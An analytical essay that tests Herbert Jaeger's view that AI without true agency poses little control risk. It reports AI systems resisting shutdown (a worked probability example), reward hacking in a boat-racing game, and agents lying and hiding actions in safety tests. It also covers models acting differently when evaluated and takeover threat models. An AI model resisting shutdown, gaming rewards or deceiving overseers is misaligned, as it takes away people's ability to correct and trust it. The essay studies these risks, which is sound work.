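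Somebody would have to build the first plant, but every cell alive today also began with machinery it didn't make. When a bacterium divides, each daughter receives a membrane, enzymes and the apparatus for reading DNA, because DNA can't build anything on its own. If a start from outside disqualified a system, it would disqualify every bacterium since the first. Jaeger calls the origin of life "the mother of a starting problem", because all the processes in a cell seem to need one another from the beginning.

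Jaeger has not answered this comparison in these texts. He could say that a cell gets its machinery from another cell, while the plant would get it from people with purposes of their own. Their histories do differ, but his account of goals is about what a system does now to stay in existence. If the plant decays unless it keeps rebuilding itself, then by his reasoning some things are good for it and others bad. He also requires an agent to act in ways that suit its surroundings, so the plant would have to find its own ore and cope when a mine ran out. If it managed that, he would have to accept it as an agent, at least in the way a bacterium is one, or add a condition to his definition.

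The plant also raises a difficulty for his claim about hardware-software separation. Each of its computers could be conventional, running programs that never alter the chip they run on. The programs would order a new chip of the same design and have a robot arm install it. The separation would hold within each computer but not for the plant as a whole, so it prevents a computer from producing itself but doesn't prevent a larger system that contains computers from doing so.

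### Robots that absorb spare parts

Real machines are very far from maintaining and building themselves. In July 2026, Jaeger told Brain Inspired that nobody is actively pursuing hardware that maintains and manufactures itself, but at least one project has a similar aim. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) describes robots that grow by taking in parts from their surroundings or from other robots. Under the project's two rules, a robot must grow by its own abilities, with help only from robots made of the same components, and it may receive nothing from outside except energy and material in the form of robots or robot parts.

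Their building block is a 280-gram bar with a battery, motors and a magnetic connector at each end. It can lengthen from 28 to 43 centimetres, but a single bar can only crawl forwards and backwards. In the main experiment, six bars joined to form a triangle and a three-pointed star, which combined into a flat shape. This shape crawled off a ledge and folded itself into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster on a slope. In another test, a robot made of these bars dropped a bar standing in for one with a dead battery and replaced it with a bar it had found.

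A person at a keyboard controlled the bars in every physical experiment, sometimes by starting pre-programmed movements. The team made 37 attempts to fold the tetrahedron while they adjusted the obstacle course and the operator learned the controls. After the last adjustment, the first success came on the sixth try. The team ran 2,000 computer simulations in which the bars moved at random for 20 minutes. The flat shape formed in 44.3% of these runs and the tetrahedron in none. Wyder and colleagues think the tetrahedron would eventually form with more runs.

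For Jaeger, self-manufacture means both making all the necessary parts and continually assembling them. These robots do some of the assembly but make none of their parts, like a cell that takes in finished enzymes instead of producing its own. People built the bars from bought components, at a material cost of more than $200 each, and a person also decided what the robots should do. The robots therefore don't have natural agency, although they show that a machine's body can change after it is built.

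### Computers that can die

Other researchers want to give up the separation between hardware and software. Ororbia and Friston (2023), in *Mortal Computation*, call ordinary software immortal because it can be copied to a new machine when the old one fails. In mortal computation, what a system has learned depends on its particular hardware and is lost when that hardware breaks.

Neuromorphic chips, whose design imitates nervous tissue, can save energy. In a conventional computer, moving data between separate memory chips and the processor takes nearly 100 times as much power as the calculations themselves. A neuromorphic chip can calculate where it stores the strengths of its connections, so the data hardly move. The drawback is that nobody can simply copy the trained system onto another chip.

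Ororbia and Friston also have a philosophical reason for proposing mortal computation, similar to Jaeger's. They hold that intelligent behaviour is inseparable from a system's effort to persist in an environment that could destroy it, and suggest that AGI may need mortal computation. Unlike Jaeger, they still consider such a system's activity computation. If they are right, Jaeger could be right that mortality matters but wrong that agency is not computational.

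Ororbia and Friston's paper is a theoretical review and doesn't report a working agent. A machine can also be mortal without maintaining itself. A light bulb, for example, can fail permanently but does nothing to prevent this. A neuromorphic chip would meet Jaeger's demand that software and hardware be inseparable, but a factory would still have to make it and someone would have to replace it. Ororbia and Friston include self-assembly and self-maintenance in their wider theory, but the chip they use as an illustration does neither.

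Jaeger calls neuromorphic computing "a tiny first step". He also mentions field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits software can rearrange. These chips are an exception to the rule that programs don't alter their hardware, but he points out that the software can choose only among arrangements the manufacturer allowed for and doesn't produce the chip.

### What Jaeger allows

Jaeger accepts that other chemistries could support life, but he doubts that metal and silicon could, because they seem too rigid. He has a good argument for this that doesn't depend on Rosen or on the regress. Most proteins fold by themselves, so a cell needs no tool to bend each one into shape. In a factory made of steel and silicon, nearly every joint and circuit needs a machine to make it, and that machine needs others to repair it. A factory that made and repaired all of its own machines might need an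 enormous number of them, which would make it very difficult, though not impossible, to build.

Jaeger's prediction that AGI, if it ever comes, will come from a biological laboratory fits this view. But the designers of such an organism would have chosen its chemistry and perhaps its food preferences. If it could still have goals of its own, then being designed doesn't rule out having them, and Jaeger can't object to a self-building factory on the grounds that people designed it. He can still correctly say that nobody has come close to building such a factory.

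## Does dangerous AI need true agency?

Since nobody is close to building a machine that maintains itself, Jaeger's account implies that no AI will have goals of its own any time soon. He infers that people have little reason to fear losing control of one. In the mimicry paper, he calls "unaligned autonomous AGI, running free outside its preconfigured computational environment" an extremely unlikely scenario, where "unaligned" means that the system pursues aims its makers do not share.

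Jaeger argues that, apart from using electricity and taking up space, an algorithm can affect the physical world only by influencing its user or by working through motors and other devices attached to its computer. People supply those devices and the rules for operating them, so he expects algorithms to keep "relying on human beings to mediate their effect on the world".

But supplying a device is different from controlling what somebody does with it. A fraudster can empty a bank account using a telephone network and computers he didn't build. Jaeger's argument also doesn't rule out an AI gaining considerable power by influencing its users. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports remarks made in Toronto in November 2026 by Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He said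 that an AI working against a company or a government could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals off against each other.

A program can also escape its author's control without being an agent by anyone's definition. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself between computers on the early internet. It spread much faster than he had intended and made thousands of machines unusable. Administrators removed it within days because it was simple and could not respond to what they did. A more capable program might be harder to remove, whether or not it had goals of its own.

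### Goals that come from somebody else

Many AI safety researchers hold that the danger depends on how competently a system pursues a goal, regardless of where the goal came from. They rarely mention Jaeger and are not answering him, but if they are right, his argument about policy fails even if his account of agency is correct. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. The robot has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is "dead". Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that the risk comes from building systems that plan and act to achieve goals, which they call agents. Jaeger would object to that word, but calling the systems something else would not make them safer. Bengio and colleagues proposed developing AI that explains and predicts without acting.

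Christiano's definition of an AI takeover doesn't mention where the systems' goals come from either. Wells reported in *Driverless* (2026) that he means AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" on Earth and nobody who wanted to stop them could. If development continues as fast as possible, he puts the chance of this within three years at "something like a coin flip". In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%. These figures are one researcher's judgments, but they don't depend on machines that produce themselves.

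Christiano worries mainly about training. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that he and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton now call the method a temporary band-aid because it rewards a high score and not actual help. A person who can't tell a correct answer from one that merely looks correct will give both the same rating. Training then favours whatever looks correct, and as a model gets better at producing convincing answers, its score becomes a less reliable guide to whether they are true.

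OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, from December 2016, describes a simple version of this problem in a boat-racing game. The program earned points for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to go round in circles hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. People had designed the game, the points and the training method, so Jaeger would be right to say that the goal came from outside the program. But none of them wanted the boat to go round in circles. Even when people impose a goal, it may not be the one they had in mind, and they may not be able to stop a powerful system from pursuing it.

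In safety tests, some newer AI agents have lied to people who stood in the way of an assigned task and have concealed what they had done.

### Why a program might resist being switched off

Suppose a company assigns an AI system a task. The system will succeed with probability 0.9 if it keeps running, and it cannot succeed if somebody switches it off. There is a 30% chance that somebody will. Its overall chance of success is therefore

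0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.63.

If the system can prevent the shutdown, its chance of success rises to 0.9. A system that chooses the plan most likely to complete the task will therefore prevent the shutdown. It would do so even if blocking the switch took so much time that its chance of success fell from 0.9 to 0.8, because 0.8 is still higher than 0.63.

Staying switched on is an instrumental goal here, one that the system pursues because it helps to achieve another goal. The system needs no drive to live. Once it has finished the task, it has no reason to keep running, whereas a bacterium that has found its sugar goes on maintaining itself. This difference is real, and it is the one Jaeger cares about, but it does not help an operator who wants to switch the system off before it has finished.

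The example assumes that the system plans for success by comparing how possible actions would affect the task. The system must also take the possibility of shutdown into account and have some means of preventing it. A chatbot that answers a single question about sugar prices does not normally meet any of these conditions. The shutdown must also be permanent, or at least last until it is too late to finish the task. Jaeger points out that an operator can store a program and reload it later without loss. If the system could rely on being restarted in time, a shutdown would not reduce its chance of success, so it would have no reason to resist.

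The example also assumes that the system's objective gives no weight to accepting shutdown, which designers could change. Suppose completing the task is worth 1 and an accepted shutdown is worth *v*. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 0.63 + 0.3*v*, and preventing shutdown is still worth 0.9. The two are equal when *v* is 0.9. Below that, the system still has a reason to interfere, and above it, the system does better when switched off, so it has a reason to provoke somebody into doing so. The right value of *v* also changes with the system's prospects, because it has to match the expected value of carrying on.

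Designers might instead train the system to follow a firm rule against interfering with its own shutdown. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about this kind of approach. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), he argues that AIs with motivations very unlike ours can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. Hinton is less hopeful and, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, thinks AI systems will naturally develop the subgoals of gaining power and preserving themselves. The arithmetic supports the weaker claim that a competent planner has an incentive to gain power and preserve itself unless its training or objective removes that incentive.

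It is hard to tell whether training has removed a system's tendency to resist being switched off. Christiano said that AI systems can detect when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what the evaluator seems to want. A system that lets testers switch it off may therefore behave differently in use.

Jaeger assumes that an AI could run free in pursuit of its ends only if those ends were its own. The shutdown example shows that this is false as a general rule, though not that a takeover is likely. The example needs only premises that Jaeger already accepts, namely that algorithms can have purposes, select among tasks without direct human intervention and contain models of the physical world.

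### Jaeger's replies

Jaeger does not work through an example like this, but he does discuss where an AI's goals come from. He holds that an algorithm always acts on behalf of some person or organization. In the 2026 interview with Sheffield, he gave the example of OpenClaw, software that lets a language model carry out tasks on a user's computer and online. Its agents run on what he says is called a "soul file", in which a person describes the agent's personality in ordinary language. He complains that people write the file, the agent behaves accordingly, and they then marvel that it did so on its own.

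This is a good reply to anyone who takes an agent's independent-sounding talk as evidence of an inner self, but it doesn't answer the safety objection, which doesn't depend on one. A soul file that told an agent to finish every task, whatever got in the way, would be enough to create the shutdown problem. How the model interprets the file also depends on training in which the file's author probably had no part. Jaeger's point is still useful in practice, because people who write the instructions can include one about accepting shutdown and refuse to let the agent rewrite the file.

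Jaeger's second reply is that people are responsible for what AI does. "Responsibility, in the end, lies with us human agents," he writes, and he asks why anyone would hand agency to a machine that has none. He is right to insist on this when a company blames its software for a decision. But people are responsible for the actions of real agents too. A man is responsible if his dog bites the postman, even though the dog has goals of its own by Jaeger's definition. The man is also responsible if his lorry rolls down a hill because he neglected the brakes. His responsibility doesn't make either accident less likely unless it leads him to take precautions.

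Jaeger's reply also doesn't settle which people are responsible. He told Sheffield that the gap between the people who assemble the training data and the people who use the model is so wide that we overlook how much human meaning went into it. That gap also makes blame difficult to assign. The user may have asked for something harmless, the company may have tested the model, and the behaviour may have come from a scoring method whose effects nobody foresaw. Lawmakers would have to decide who should have checked what, and the observation that the machine is blameless doesn't help them much.

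Jaeger's third reply is that talk of superintelligence distracts from the harm existing systems do. Others agree. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* describes such talk as an "apparatus of power" that turns immediate questions about corporate accountability, lost jobs and biased algorithms into abstract puzzles, and makes the people building AI seem indispensable. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organization, is more moderate. It says it takes both present and long-term risks seriously, but that outsized attention to AGI and superintelligence weakens efforts to govern AI.

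They may be right about how public attention works. But whether a warning is a distraction depends on how likely the danger is, so Jaeger can't use the charge of distraction to show that the danger is small. The interests of the people giving the warning don't determine how likely the danger is either. Christiano also doesn't seem to be promoting the industry, since he wants developers to stop training bigger and smarter models until they have better safeguards.

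Jaeger wants something quite similar. He told Sheffield that AI development is in a race to the bottom, that "we need to slow down", and that people should test each step and see its consequences before taking the next. His general reason is that every intervention in a complex system has unintended consequences, which he calls one of the most robust findings in the history of science. If so, it is hard to see why he is confident that software with imposed goals, connected to much of the world's economy, will remain under control. The principle gives him the same reason to worry that Christiano has, whether or not the software is alive.

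He also warns that people could lose control without any machine rebelling, by giving their own agency away to systems that have no judgment and can't take responsibility, until the computer is using the person. For example, a bank might let a model decide on loans and then dismiss the staff who knew how to overrule it. If enough institutions did the same, people could lose much of their influence without any AI having sought it. This worry goes well beyond the deceptive chatbots he usually has in mind when he writes about present AI, and it is compatible with most of what the safety researchers say.

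They also disagree less about the word "alignment" than Jaeger supposes. He writes that the alignment problem is how to adjust powerful tools to human needs, not how to adjust ourselves to superior beings. Christiano, in Patel's summary, wants a superintelligence that does what we ask in the way we mean it, which also means adjusting the machine.

Jaeger's claim that algorithms cannot cope with problems nobody has defined for them is the only part of his position that answers the objection that AI could be dangerous without true agency. If the claim is right, algorithms will not be competent enough to outwit people in the real world, whatever their goals. This claim can be tested, unlike his claims about agency.

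### Testing the predicted limits

Jaeger predicts that algorithms "cannot compete with us" where a task calls for common sense, contains misleading information or requires reframing the problem. AI systems have since solved important open problems in mathematics, but this doesn't refute him, because he had already counted long proofs among the well-defined tasks. A proof starts from a fixed statement and must obey fixed rules. One might reply that finding a proof can require new concepts, which is close to the reframing he says algorithms can't do, but the results were still in a field where he expected machines to excel.

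Forecasting is a better test because only part of the task is well defined. Contest organizers write questions that will have definite answers by a certain date, but forecasters have to find the relevant facts themselves among news reports that are incomplete, contradictory and sometimes false. This is how Jaeger describes a large world.

The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares professional forecasters with AI bots. In Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, a team of ten professionals finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time, so the result is a statistical tie. The bots had been much further behind a year earlier:

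| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A tie in one season doesn't prove that the two are equal. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots did far worse than the best ten. But these scores are very hard to reconcile with the claim that algorithms cannot compete when information is ambiguous. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't match the best people on social and political questions, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he says he has changed his mind. He works with a company that makes AI forecasters, so he has a stake, but he also cites a July announcement by the Forecasting Research Institute that AI agents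 had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark.

Jaeger could reply that people still supply the frame. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, explains that an AI forecaster is usually an ordinary language model inside a "scaffold", a program that guides it through a long research process with prompts, tools and advice. The designers have done some of the thinking. But the advice in a scaffold is about how to do research in general, like a training course for human forecasters, and it can't list the relevant facts for a question nobody has asked yet. A safer reply would be that the bots answer questions other people chose and don't care about the answers. Both points are true, but they concern agency, not competence.

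Research is harder to define in advance than forecasting, and the evidence on research fits Jaeger's view better. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether AI systems could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The AI systems could run experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best attempts achieved only 15% of the human method's gain.

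Owen and Bye contrast this with the open-ended improvement of a predefined score, which AI can do. Jaeger would expect that contrast. But the test used only one human method, which was successful and which its inventors had thought worth publishing. Most human researchers with the same budget might also have failed to match it. A system that achieves 15% of the gain also shows some ability, whereas Jaeger writes as if algorithms had none.

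Epoch AI has also tried to automate its own work, including graphic design and the planning of research projects. These tasks require gathering context before starting. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models scored 65% on average. An earlier, smaller attempt by a single researcher, using his own tasks, had failed at every one. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. Gathering context includes working out which facts matter, so these results fit Jaeger's account of the problem of relevance, though they don't prove that this is where the models fell short.

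The shortfall may not last. Later in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report for the evaluation organization METR, found that the abilities AI needs for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. Jaeger says that larger models and more data will not help, because the obstacle is how the systems are organized. If models of the same basic design keep improving at ill-defined work, that explanation will become hard to defend.

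For now, Epoch AI's results count against the shortest of Christiano's timelines. He thinks there is about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down, and he is particularly worried about AI that rapidly improves AI. Models that struggle to invent a new training method are less likely to start that process so soon. This gives Jaeger some support for thinking that runaway AI is not imminent, but the support comes from what the models can't yet do and would be just as strong if they had goals of their own.
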